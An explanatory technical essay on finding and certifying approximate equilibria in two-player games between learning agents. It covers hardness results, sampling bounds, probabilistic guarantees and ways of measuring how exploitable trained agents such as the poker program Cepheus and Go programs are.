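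The choices at a node also affect the next nodes in the circuit, which gives the players an unwanted incentive. Bernasconi and Castiglioni make many copies of each node and add a term M(x − y)² to each copy, with M ranging from negative to positive values across the copies. In some copies, this term almost exactly cancels the incentive.

### Why minimising a score is easier

A network that learns a fixed task also has a score with many dips, but gradient descent easily finds an approximate local minimum. If the score lies between −B and B, this takes roughly BL/epsilon steps, however many variables there are. For B = 1, L = 4 and epsilon = 0.01, that is on the order of 400 steps.

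When a single learner minimizes a score, each step lowers the score by some minimum amount until the slope is almost flat. The score can't fall below −B, so the path to a resting point can't be very long. In a min-max game the score doesn't fall steadily, so a path can continue for exponentially many steps while the score stays between −1 and 1.

Daskalakis and colleagues also point out that in a game, the score doesn't help the players tell how far along the path they are, because the same few values can recur on every stretch of it. In a minimisation problem, a lower score means that the learner is further along.

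### What worst-case hardness leaves open

If PPAD-hard problems are intractable, no method finds local equilibria quickly for every smooth score. A method could still be fast on the scores that arise when people train networks, which are very different from the hard examples. With the constants in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof, each player has more than 10¹⁹ variables and epsilon is below 10⁻⁴². A more careful proof could probably improve these numbers a great deal, but for now the theorem gives little information about an epsilon of 0.01 in a game of ordinary size.

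Learning an equilibrium is sometimes much easier in typical games than in the worst case. Some games have an equilibrium in which no player randomises, but no simple learning rule finds one in every such game. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that when there are many players, a simple rule succeeds in all but a tiny fraction of these games. Two-player min-max games would need a separate analysis.

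The proofs also assume limits on the players' choices, whereas network weights often have none. Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, observe that without limits, a developer can find a local equilibrium of small radius by minimising the score over both players' weights at once. This works if the score is smooth and bounded, because the minimisation leads to a pair of weight settings where both slopes are close to zero, which is enough for such an equilibrium. With limits, this method can fail because the lowest score may lie at an edge where the max player can still raise it. In matching pennies, for example, the score xy is lowest at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and at both points the max player gains by moving away from its limit.

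The shortcut makes a local equilibrium easy to find, but it also suggests that a local equilibrium of small radius isn't very useful. A pair can qualify even though the max player has done as badly as possible, as at (1, 1) in the chasing game.

Asking for a larger radius doesn't help, because local equilibria may then not exist. Mangoubi and Vishnoi's example is the score sin(x + y) with no limits on x and y. One player tries to move x + y to a peak of the sine, and the other to a trough. A pair at a peak qualifies as a local equilibrium up to a radius of about √(2 epsilon), and no pair qualifies beyond that. Mangoubi and Vishnoi put the threshold lower, at √epsilon.

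### An opponent that can only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi propose a different goal, the greedy adversarial equilibrium, in which the max player has limited powers of search. From its current position, it can follow only paths on which the score keeps rising, or is nearly level and curves upwards. The min player considers the highest score that such a path could reach, instead of the highest score anywhere. A pair is a greedy adversarial equilibrium if

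- y is approximately a local maximum of the score for the current x, and
- x is approximately a local minimum of the highest score that the max player can reach from y, after some smoothing to remove sudden jumps.

Such a pair exists for every bounded score whose curvature changes at a limited rate. The algorithm finds one from any starting point, and the number of evaluations it needs is polynomial in the number of variables and in 1/epsilon. If the score is strongly convex-concave, meaning that it curves upward for the minimizing player and downward for the maximizing player by at least a fixed amount, the pair is also close to an ordinary equilibrium, with a gap of order epsilon².

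This definition excludes (1, 1) in the chasing game, because the max player's score is at its lowest there and rises all the way as it moves to −1. But a pair very close to (1, 1) can still pass. The theorem assumes that choices have no limits, but the same idea applies to this game, where they do. Suppose y = 1 and x is slightly below 1. Moving away from 1 would at first lower the max player's score, so it has no path along which its score keeps rising, and the most it can score is (1 − x)², or almost 0. The min player therefore settles just short of 1, where an opponent that starts at −1 scores almost 4. A min player trained in this way may do very badly against an opponent trained from scratch, even though it is safe from one that improves gradually from its current policy.

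### Can any learning rule reach equilibrium in every game?

All the difficulties so far come from scores that are not convex-concave. Other research looks at finite games in which the players' payoffs need not sum to zero. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some of these games, no learning rule from a broad class is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. The class includes every rule that changes the players' policies continuously, without randomness or memory of earlier rounds, even if the rule uses complete knowledge of the game.

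The strict standard of convergence used here requires the equilibria to be exactly the points to which play can return, even with arbitrarily small nudges to the players along the way. This rules out all cycles and near-cycles.

The example has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that met the standard would have to draw the whole set of policy pairs steadily into that loop. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the set has none, in the sense that a rubber band placed anywhere inside the set can shrink to a point without leaving it. Play from some starting points must therefore never reach the equilibria.

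Milionis and colleagues extend the result to approximate equilibria, with an epsilon of up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. This version applies to a whole region of games around the example, so it does not depend on a numerical coincidence. But it requires the points of return to be exactly the epsilon-equilibria. A rule that always settled on one exact equilibrium would not qualify, because it would leave the other epsilon-equilibria and never come back. Milionis and colleagues show that such a rule exists for almost every game, by moving straight toward an equilibrium chosen in advance.

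Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, interpret the theorem more narrowly. The exact version depends on a game with a continuous loop of equilibria, which almost no game has, and on the strictest of several definitions of convergence. Convergent rules exist under weaker definitions. They argue that the real obstacle is computing a rule's next step.

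Biggar and colleagues prove that, for the rule that heads straight for an equilibrium, the direction of a step is at least as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium. The direction of a single step defines a line that contains the equilibrium, and they give a polynomial-time method for finding an equilibrium on a given line. A fast way to compute the direction would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule that always converges, even one that needs exponentially many steps. They have not proved the conjecture, and they show that a common style of proof is unlikely to settle it.

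These obstacles don't apply to finite two-player zero-sum games. Their equilibria always form a convex set, which has no hole, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Learning rules also work much better in these games. Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, for instance, converges in zero-sum games but cycles in some others. Developers can't use linear programming on networks because the table would be too large, with a row for every setting of one network's weights and a column for every setting of the other's.

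### Convex-concave games beneath the weights

Many games between networks still contain a simple game. Suppose each player in matching pennies has a network that outputs its bias. The score may be a very irregular function of the weights, but it is still xy as a function of the two biases. Such games are called hidden convex-concave games. The simple game guarantees that an equilibrium exists, provided the networks can produce the right outputs.

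Training can still fail to reach the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues proved that gradient descent-ascent circles in hidden matching pennies much as it does in the ordinary game. In continuous time, each player's weights, however many there are, move back and forth along a single curve, because the opponent affects only their speed and direction along it. The system therefore reduces to two numbers, which typically repeat in a fixed cycle from suitable starting points. With discrete steps, the players drift outwards.

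Training can also stop at points that are not equilibria of the simple game. Suppose the min player's weights are at a dip where its bias is 0.2, so that every small change raises the bias, although some distant setting would give a bias of 0. Suppose the max player's weights are at a peak where its bias is 0.5. The min player would need a lower bias to improve and the max player a higher one, but no small step gives either. Training therefore stays at (0.2, 0.5), with a gap of 0.7, and returns there after a small disturbance. Neither more training nor smaller steps will reduce the gap.

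Very wide networks can avoid such traps. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis proved that two of them, trained by gradient descent-ascent with alternating updates, reach an epsilon-equilibrium with high probability under these conditions:

- Each network has two layers and a smooth activation function, and starts from suitable random weights.
- The score is strongly convex in the min player's outputs and strongly concave in the max player's.
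- Apart from a separate term for each player, the score is linear in each player's outputs, as xy is.
- The number of hidden units is at least of order n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. This ignores logarithms and a factor that depends on the curvature of the score.

The probability is over the random starting weights. The number of steps grows like log(1/epsilon), so each extra digit of accuracy takes about the same amount of additional training.

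Width helps because a wide network can change its outputs substantially while its weights move only a little. At a random starting point, some small change to the weights will usually move the outputs in any desired direction, so there is no dip like the one at 0.2. The proof shows that the weights never move far enough during training to lose this property. This is harder to prove for a game than for ordinary training, because each player keeps changing the direction of the other's updates. If the property were lost, a problem known as rank collapse, the guarantee would no longer hold.

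The required width is far beyond normal practice. For 50,000 images with 3,000 inputs each, and with all constants set to 1, n³/d is about 40 billion hidden units. In ordinary training, the corresponding requirement grows in proportion to n instead of n³. The theorem also does not cover plain matching pennies, because xy has no curvature in either player's bias. It would apply if a small penalty were added on each bias, but the bound on the number of steps grows with the cube of L divided by the least curvature, so making the penalty ten times weaker can multiply the bound by 1,000.

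Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a related result for games in which the networks stay fixed and the players choose the inputs, as an attacker does when searching for an input that fools a model. If the networks have random weights, alternating updates again reach an epsilon-equilibrium with high probability, in about 1/epsilon steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Trained networks don't have random weights, so the result doesn't directly cover attacks on deployed models.

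### How a single network can play a mixture

The chasing game has no equilibrium in single choices because the max player needs to choose between −1 and 1 at random, with equal probability. A network can do that if it receives a random number as an extra input. It could output −1 when the number is negative and 1 when it is positive, so one fixed setting of the weights would play the equilibrium mixture. AlphaStar had an input of this kind, an opening plan drawn at random from human games.

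*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain why training a single pair of networks can make sense. It distinguishes a network's weights from its model, the function or probability distribution that the weights produce. In a generative adversarial network, for example, the score is convex-concave in the models (the distribution of generated images and the function that judges them) but not in the weights. The probability of winning a game of StarCraft II has the same structure.

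That is not yet enough for the minimax theorem, because the set of available models may not be convex. A half-and-half mixture of two networks' behaviour may not be something that any single network of the same size can produce. Gidel and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. If the players may mix networks of a given size, an equilibrium exists.
2. A mixture of relatively few networks comes close to it.
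3. One larger network can reproduce that small mixture.

If the score is linear in each player's model, then for every epsilon above zero, some pair of single networks forms an approximate limited-capacity equilibrium. "Limited capacity" means that each player can only choose policies that networks of the original size can represent. The equilibrium policies may need larger networks, and an opponent with a larger network than the theorem allows for may still exploit them. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them with gradient descent-ascent, which could circle around them or stop at a local optimum on the way.

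## What an approximate equilibrium with a given probability states

Like many results in this field, the theorem about very wide networks states that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the output is an epsilon-equilibrium. Epsilon limits how much either player could gain by deviating, and delta limits the probability that the procedure produces policies that fail to meet that standard. Computer scientists call such guarantees probably approximately correct (PAC), where "probably" refers to delta and "approximately" to epsilon.

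Suppose a procedure has an epsilon of 0.02 and a delta of 0.05. If many developers ran it independently, on average at least 95 per cent of them would get a 0.02-equilibrium. The rest could get a pair with the largest possible gap, because the guarantee doesn't limit how bad a failure can be. The 95 per cent describes the procedure, much as it does for a confidence interval, and any particular pair the procedure produces either is a 0.02-equilibrium or isn't.

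Delta is not the chance of losing to an opponent. In matching pennies, a player who tosses a fair penny loses half of all rounds, yet two players who both follow this policy are always in an exact equilibrium. The toss is part of the policy, and epsilon is measured on payoffs already averaged over it.

Delta instead concerns chance in how the policies come about, which can enter at several points:

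- The payoffs may come from samples, such as simulated games or dealt hands of poker.
- Training may depend on random starting weights, the order of the examples or exploratory moves.
- The final test may use a limited number of games, so that a bad pair looks good by luck.

A theorem often covers only one of these. The result about wide networks, for example, concerns the starting weights and assumes the score is known. If a developer relies on several guarantees, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. This is called the union bound, and it holds even if the failures are related.

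### A game estimated from samples

Suppose each player has ten actions, so the payoff table has 100 entries. Each entry is the max player's average payoff for one pair of actions, and all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The averages are unknown, but a simulator returns a random payoff for any pair of actions. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, analyse the straightforward approach of sampling every entry m times, filling the table with the sample averages and finding an equilibrium of the estimated game.

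Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of m independent payoffs is far from the true value:

chance of an error of at least t ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

For a single entry, about 18,400 samples are enough to keep the error below 0.01 with probability 0.95. But the table has 100 entries, and if each may fail with probability 0.05, as many as five could be wrong on average. To keep the whole table within 0.01 with probability 0.95, we can allow each entry a failure probability of only 0.0005. The union bound then gives the condition

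100 × 2e^(−2m × 0.01²) ≤ 0.05,

so m must be at least ln(4,000)/0.0002, or about 41,500. The whole table takes about 4.1 million samples. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes this combination of separate intervals and a correction for their number as a standard approach.

Now suppose that every entry is within 0.01 of the truth. Let (x, y) be an equilibrium of the estimated game and v its value. In the estimated game, no opponent can score more than v against x. In the true game none can score more than v + 0.01, because averaging over the entries can't produce a larger error than the entries themselves have. In the same way, y guarantees the max player at least v − 0.01. The true gap is therefore at most

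(v + 0.01) − (v − 0.01) = 0.02.

The pair is a 0.02-equilibrium of the true game with probability at least 0.95. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any number of players, each player's possible gain is at most twice the error. If the developer solves the estimated game to within a gap of 0.005, the true gap is at most 0.025.

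In this calculation, the number of samples needed per entry is much more sensitive to epsilon than to delta. Reducing delta from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number from 41,500 to about 61,000, and even a delta of one in a million requires only about 95,600. Halving epsilon quadruples the number of samples.

The calculation also overstates the chance of error. Even in the noisiest case, where every payoff is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, the chance of an error above 0.01 anywhere in the table would be about 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent. In their experiments, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues likewise found accurate equilibria more often than their bounds predicted.

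A developer may want to check the estimates during sampling and stop as soon as they are good enough. Each check is another chance to accept a bad estimate, so Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give each check its own share of delta. They also stop sampling any action once the data show that another action is better whatever the opponent does.

### Two tables from real agents

Tuyls and colleagues applied such bounds to recorded results between three versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. With only 63, 65 and 133 games for the three pairings, they could bound the error at 0.15 only with probability 0.78. The strongest version is therefore a 0.3-equilibrium with that probability. If a win counts as 1 and an even match as 0.5, a 0.3-equilibrium could still lose 80 per cent of its games to one of the other versions, although the recorded results make such losses very unlikely here. The comparison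 also covers only these three programs, so it gives no information about an opponent designed to exploit the strongest one.

Their other table covered three policies per player in Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck, and used 100 samples per entry. Outcomes range from −13 to 13 chips. A range of 26 instead of 1 multiplies the required number of samples by 26², or 676, and Tuyls and colleagues calculate that keeping the error within 0.05 chips with probability 0.95 would take 886,000 samples per entry. By the same formula, 100 samples only keep the error within about 4.7 chips with the same probability, so the result is only guaranteed to be a 9.4-equilibrium.

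The union bound doesn't work directly when there are infinitely many policies. In *Regression Equilibrium*, Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2019) study companies that compete to make accurate predictions, each choosing from an infinite family of prediction rules. Instead of the number of rules, they use the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how flexible it is. If the pseudo-dimension is finite for every company, a moderate number of samples yields an epsilon-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − delta. If it is infinite for one company, an equilibrium on the sampled customers may not be one for the whole population.

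### Why greater accuracy costs so much

Every method needs on the order of 1/epsilon² samples in at least some games. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) derives a closely related bound from a simple example. A player has two options. One always gives a payoff of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with a probability of either 0.49 or 0.51, and otherwise 0. Choosing the wrong option lowers the average payoff by 0.01.

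After 2,500 trials of the uncertain option, the sample average has a standard deviation of 0.01, as large as the difference the player needs to detect, so the average falls on the wrong side of 1/2 about 16 per cent of the time. If the probabilities were 0.495 and 0.505, the player would need 10,000 trials to do as well.

Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) show in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* that, in the worst case, any method needs at least order 1/epsilon² samples, even for a constant probability of success. They also show that it can be much easier to meet the weaker goal of getting the pair's score within epsilon of the value of the game. In matching pennies, order 1/epsilon samples are enough for this goal.

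Sampling errors leave both players with small biases x and y, each of order 1/√m after m samples. The score xy is then of order 1/m, but the gap |x| + |y| is of order 1/√m. A high-probability guarantee about the score is therefore much weaker than one about equilibrium.

### Learning from play

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent samples of a fixed quantity. Players who learn as they play don't produce such samples, because an unlucky payoff in one round changes their policies in later rounds. But if each estimate is correct on average given everything that has happened so far, the running total of the errors is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on a fair coin and may change the stake after every round.

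The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's argument to such totals. If no single error is larger than c, then after T rounds the total error exceeds

c√(2T ln(1/p))

with probability at most p. The average error therefore shrinks like 1/√T, as it does for independent samples.

*Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2020) applies this to players who estimate their losses from sampled play. A player's true regret is the regret calculated from its estimates plus a martingale, and the two players' true regrets bound the gap of the average policies as before. The bound depends on the failure probability p through √(ln(1/p)), whereas earlier bounds for a leading poker method grew like √(1/p). For p = 0.001, these factors are about 2.6 and 32.

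Suppose both players in the 10 × 10 game use multiplicative weights and learn, after each round, what each of their actions would have earned against the action the opponent took. About 640,000 rounds are then enough to guarantee, with probability 0.95, that their average policies have a gap of at most 0.02. Sampling error accounts for about 0.017 of this gap, and the ordinary regret bound accounts for the rest.

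That calculation includes a union bound over each player's ten actions, because the martingale inequality applies only to a deviation chosen in advance and the best deviation depends on the samples. Farina and colleagues seem to skip this step when they move from regret to the gap. The omission makes little difference with ten actions, but the missing term could be large in a game with a vast number of policies.

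Players who see less may need more rounds. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a recent lower bound for learners who see their own payoff but not the opponent's action. In some games with two actions per player, such a learner's total expected shortfall from the value over T rounds grows at least like √T. Its average expected shortfall therefore falls no faster than 1/√T, so reducing it to epsilon takes at least on the order of 1/epsilon² rounds.

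### From an expected gap to a probability

Some theorems bound the expected gap without using delta. For example, *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that the expected sum of the gaps over T rounds is at most of order √T for any fixed game with a unique equilibrium. A pair from a randomly chosen round therefore has an expected gap of at most order 1/√T.

Markov's inequality converts an expected gap into a probability. Because a gap is never negative,

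chance of a gap of at least a ≤ (expected gap)/a.

If the expected gap is 0.01, the chance of a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 10 per cent, because more frequent gaps of that size would alone push the average above 0.01. Similarly, the chance of a gap of 1 is at most 1 per cent. With the same expected gap, 99 runs in 100 could have no gap while the other has a gap of 1, the largest possible.

With this conversion, a small delta requires many rounds. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.02 with probability 0.95 requires an expected gap of at most 0.001. If the expected gap shrinks like 1/√T, reaching 0.001 takes 100 times as many rounds as reaching 0.01.

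A guarantee with a delta also gives an expected gap, but the failures count in full. With payoffs between 0 and 1 the gap can't exceed 1, so a gap of at most 0.02 with probability 0.95 gives an expected gap of at most

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069.

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, aim for an expected gap below epsilon, but their main guarantee is that the gap is below epsilon except with probability delta. If the largest possible gap is 1, setting delta equal to epsilon then gives an expected gap of at most 2 epsilon and adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of samples.

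### A small gain does not mean a nearby policy

Suppose the players play matching pennies for a stake of 0.01 instead of 1, so that the score is 0.01xy. If the min player always shows heads and the max player tosses fairly, the max player can gain only 0.01 by deviating, so the pair is a 0.01-equilibrium even though the min player's policy is as far as possible from the fair toss. A developer who used this policy at the original stake could lose 1 per round.

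Parts of a larger game can have low stakes for the same reason. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and chance alone leads to a certain endgame in one game out of 100, a player who handles that endgame as badly as possible loses at most 0.01 per game on average. A developer who examines the policy in that endgame may find play that looks nothing like an equilibrium.

The situation is different if the opponent can steer the game to that endgame. Freihaut and colleagues give a three-state example in which a learner imitates recorded equilibrium play. In the starting state, one player chooses between a harmless state and a version of matching pennies. Choosing matching pennies is a mistake against a well-prepared opponent, so the recordings never show how to play it. Even if the learner copies the recorded play perfectly, an opponent can choose matching pennies and exploit the learner there, and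 more recordings of the same kind don't help.

The definition of an epsilon-equilibrium includes such deviations, so in a true 0.01-equilibrium this opponent could gain at most 0.01 by deviating. An error rate of 0.01 on recorded play does not limit how much the opponent could gain.

### Average gains and rare losses

An epsilon of 0.01 still allows an opponent to win every time on 1 per cent of cases. Suppose a defender receives cases at random, and the score is 1 if the attacker succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the attacker could raise its success rate from 0 to 1 per cent by changing its policy, it could gain 0.01. The new policy might succeed with probability 0.01 on every case, or always succeed on one case in 100 and never on the others. Epsilon is the same for both, and with a million cases a day, either policy would succeed about 10,000 times.

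If the attacker can choose the case, however, the second defender loses every time. A correct description of the game then has to include the choice of case as one of the attacker's moves. In that game, the attacker can gain 0.01 against the first defender and 1 against the second, so a guarantee for randomly drawn cases doesn't carry over to cases the attacker chooses.

An epsilon-equilibrium also allows a player to make very bad moves occasionally. A policy may still qualify with an epsilon of 0.01 if it is optimal in 99 rounds out of 100 and loses a payoff of 1 in the other. A stricter definition, the well-supported epsilon-equilibrium, requires every action a player ever uses to have a payoff within epsilon of the player's best action.

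The pair from the sampled 10 × 10 game meets this stricter standard with an epsilon of 0.02 if the developer solves the estimated game exactly. Every action in use is then a best response in the estimated game, so it is within 0.02 of the best in the true game. Learning rules that always keep some random exploration generally don't meet the standard, because they continue to use actions known to be bad.

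### Neural networks and the missing delta

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, train a group of agents, each against the opponent in the group that does best against it. They prove that a version of this method converges to an O(epsilon)-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − O(delta) in convex-concave games. The O means "up to a constant factor", so the theorem doesn't give numbers for a particular game.

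The proof allows each training step half the failure probability of the step before, so the total never exceeds twice delta, however many steps there are. The sample size required at each step depends on this probability only through its logarithm, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps taken so far.

Zhong and colleagues then test the method with neural networks in simulated sumo wrestling and other games. The theorem no longer applies in these tests. They describe the theorem as mainly a sanity check whose assumptions do not necessarily hold for neural networks.

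The delta in such a theorem accounts for unlucky samples, which become rarer as the sample size grows. A network can also fail for reasons unrelated to sampling. In the earlier game with the score (x − y)² and choices between 0 and 1, players who start at x = 0.4 and y = 0.9 fail every time, even with exact slopes and however small delta is. For networks of ordinary size, no general theorem gives the probability of a better starting point, so a developer has to estimate it by training repeatedly.

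### Repeating a training run

Suppose each independent run produces an acceptable pair with probability 0.9. The chance that three runs all fail is then 0.001. But the extra runs help only if the developer can recognise a good one, because a run chosen at random still fails with probability 0.1.

The runs must also fail independently. In the sampled 10 × 10 game, solving the same estimated table again would reproduce its errors, so the developer would have to draw new samples for each run.

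A developer who can't tell good runs from bad ones can mix the policies from all the runs, drawing one at random before each game. The mixture's exploitability is at most the average of the separate policies' exploitabilities. If nine policies have an exploitability of 0.02 and one has an exploitability of 1, the mixture's is at most 0.118. This rules out an exploitability of 1 but doesn't guarantee 0.02.

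Zhang and Sandholm show how to recognise a good run in some games by computing a certificate, an upper bound on the gap of a particular pair of policies. Their method builds a partial map of the game from complete playthroughs. Where the map ends, the method uses the lowest and highest payoffs still possible. It also estimates the probabilities of chance events, such as which card comes next, and adds a margin for sampling error. After t playthroughs, the bounds are valid for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t².

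If the bound is small, the developer can accept the pair however it was trained. In Zhang and Sandholm's experiments, the method gave useful bounds after exploring only a small part of the game. Suppose a developer does three independent runs that each succeed with probability 0.9, and each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.001. All three runs fail with probability at most 0.001, and at least one certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.003, so the chance of failing to correctly identify a good pair is at most 0.004. This assumes that the certificates are tight enough to reveal a good pair. In games too large to explore this way, developers usually train new opponents against the policy, which can prove that the policy is weak if an opponent wins but can't prove that it is strong.

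### What ten runs show

Suppose a developer can measure the gap exactly and nine runs out of ten produce a 0.02-equilibrium. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 55.5 to 99.7 per cent, so delta could be as low as 0.003 or as high as 0.445.

Ten successes in ten runs are not enough to show that delta, the probability of failure, is small. A procedure that fails in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that delta is at most 0.05, a developer needs 59 runs without a failure. To show that it is at most 0.01, the developer needs 299.

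## Measuring how exploitable a trained agent is

To count good training runs, we need to measure how exploitable each agent is. In a small game, a computer can calculate this exactly. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best response to it is a one-player problem. The computer solves it by finding the best action at each of the last decisions in the game, then working backwards to the first.

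If the game has hidden information, an opponent's best action depends on what the agent is likely to hold. Kuhn poker, for example, uses a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the higher card wins. Suppose the agent always bets another chip with the king and bluffs half the time with the jack. If the agent bets and the opponent has the queen, folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. The agent bets twice as often with the king as with the jack, so calling loses 2/3 of a chip on average, which is better than folding. If the agent bluffed less than a third of the time, the opponent would do better to fold.

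Kuhn poker has 12 of these decision points. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 3 × 10¹⁴. Timbers and colleagues put the number at around 10¹⁶⁰ for the no-limit version and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, far too many for any computer to go through.

### Limit hold'em: an exact answer

In 2011, a faster method that uses regularities in the hidden cards and payoffs made it feasible to calculate an exact best response in limit hold'em. Researchers had long thought that even this variant of poker was too large for such a calculation. The results showed that the top programs in the annual computer poker competition, which beat one another by tiny margins, differed widely in exploitability.

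Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that their program Cepheus had essentially solved the game. Cepheus learned through self-play, using a form of regret matching that keeps separate regret totals for every decision. No total can fall below zero, so an action that did badly early on is tried again as soon as it proves useful. Training took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and made 1,579 passes through the whole game.

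Standard regret theory guarantees a good average policy, but the researchers had noticed that the current policy's exploitability also tended towards zero. When they measured both, the current policy was less exploitable, so they kept it and discarded the average. They could make this choice without a theorem about the current policy because they could calculate exploitability exactly.

Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over the two seats. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In the dealer's seat, Cepheus wins at least 87.7 thousandths per hand on average, and in the other seat it limits any dealer to at most 89.7. The difference between these bounds is about 2 thousandths, roughly twice the exploitability, because the exploitability is averaged over both seats.

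Bowling and colleagues call a game essentially solved if a lifetime of play can't statistically distinguish the policy from a perfect one at 95 per cent confidence. They imagine an opponent who plays the best response without a single mistake, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over the lifetime has a standard deviation of

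5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 thousandths.

A normally distributed average falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in 20. Here, 1.64 standard deviations is about 1.05 thousandths. If exploitability is lower than this, the perfect opponent has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of play. Bowling and colleagues round the threshold to 1 thousandth, and Cepheus just meets it.

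The exploitability figure comes from an exact calculation on the finished policy. The 95 per cent describes only what an opponent could establish by playing, and is unrelated to delta, the probability that training fails. The perfect opponent would still finish ahead in about 94 of every 100 lifetimes of play, and a computer that played ten lifetimes' worth of hands would almost certainly detect the weakness.

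In an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) matched Cepheus against older programs. The table gives average losses in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of about 2.5 for the losses to Cepheus.

| Program | Loss to its best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 |
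| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

Even a match against a nearly perfect player such as Cepheus is a poor test of exploitability. Cepheus plays close to equilibrium, so it doesn't target an opponent's particular mistakes. Hyperborean 2009 does slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version, but it is far more exploitable. Hyperborean 2011 and CFR-BR do about equally well against Cepheus, although one is almost three times as exploitable as the other.

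### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

In larger games, developers freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it. Because the agent no longer changes, the circling that affects two learners doesn't arise. A best response would win at least as much on average as the new opponent does, so the opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often. The value of the game is then 0.5. If an opponent wins 80 per cent of its games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3, apart from sampling error. If the opponent wins only 40 per cent, its training did not find a best response, which would win at least half, so the result does not show how exploitable the agent is.

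Now suppose the agent wins all of 1,000 test games. If its true loss rate against this opponent were p, it would do so with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent for p = 0.003. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the loss rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. But this bound applies only to this opponent. Another opponent might win every game, and a million more games against the first one wouldn't reveal that.

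Timbers and colleagues developed a general method for training such opponents. It searches ahead from the current position, guided by a neural network that estimates who is winning and suggests moves. The method uses the agent's own policy to choose the agent's moves in this search and to calculate how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand, as in the Kuhn poker example.

They first tested the method on cases where they knew or could compute the true answer. The trained opponents achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the exact figure against rough approximations of equilibrium in seven small games, and about 90 per cent against an agent that acts at random in limit hold'em.

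The estimates are much less reliable in large games. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, the method won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A simpler method designed for poker had earlier won between 522 and 4,020 against the original program, depending on which actions the opponent could use. The highest figure came from an opponent that could only check or call in the first two betting rounds. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 on average. If the reconstruction is faithful, the general method missed more than two-thirds of what an opponent could win.

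In Go, Timbers and colleagues tested two agents trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught board-game program. The weaker agent won 23 per cent of its games against the stronger one. Trained opponents won about 20 per cent of their games against the weaker agent and 40 per cent against the stronger one. Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker agent is less exploitable. But both opponents won less than half their games, so neither result gives a useful lower bound on exploitability, and the two results can't be used to rank the agents.

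The opponent then trained on a curriculum, first against an agent that searched very little before each move, then against versions that searched more and more. Its win rate rose to around 90 per cent, according to the paper's text. Another research group, reading the paper's graph, puts it at 90 per cent against an agent without search and 65 per cent against one with full search. By either account, the agents were already exploitable, but the first training method had not shown it.

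### Beating KataGo without playing well

The other group, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), carried out a more thorough attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained opponents, which they call adversaries, against frozen versions of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries started from random weights and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. They could run its network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

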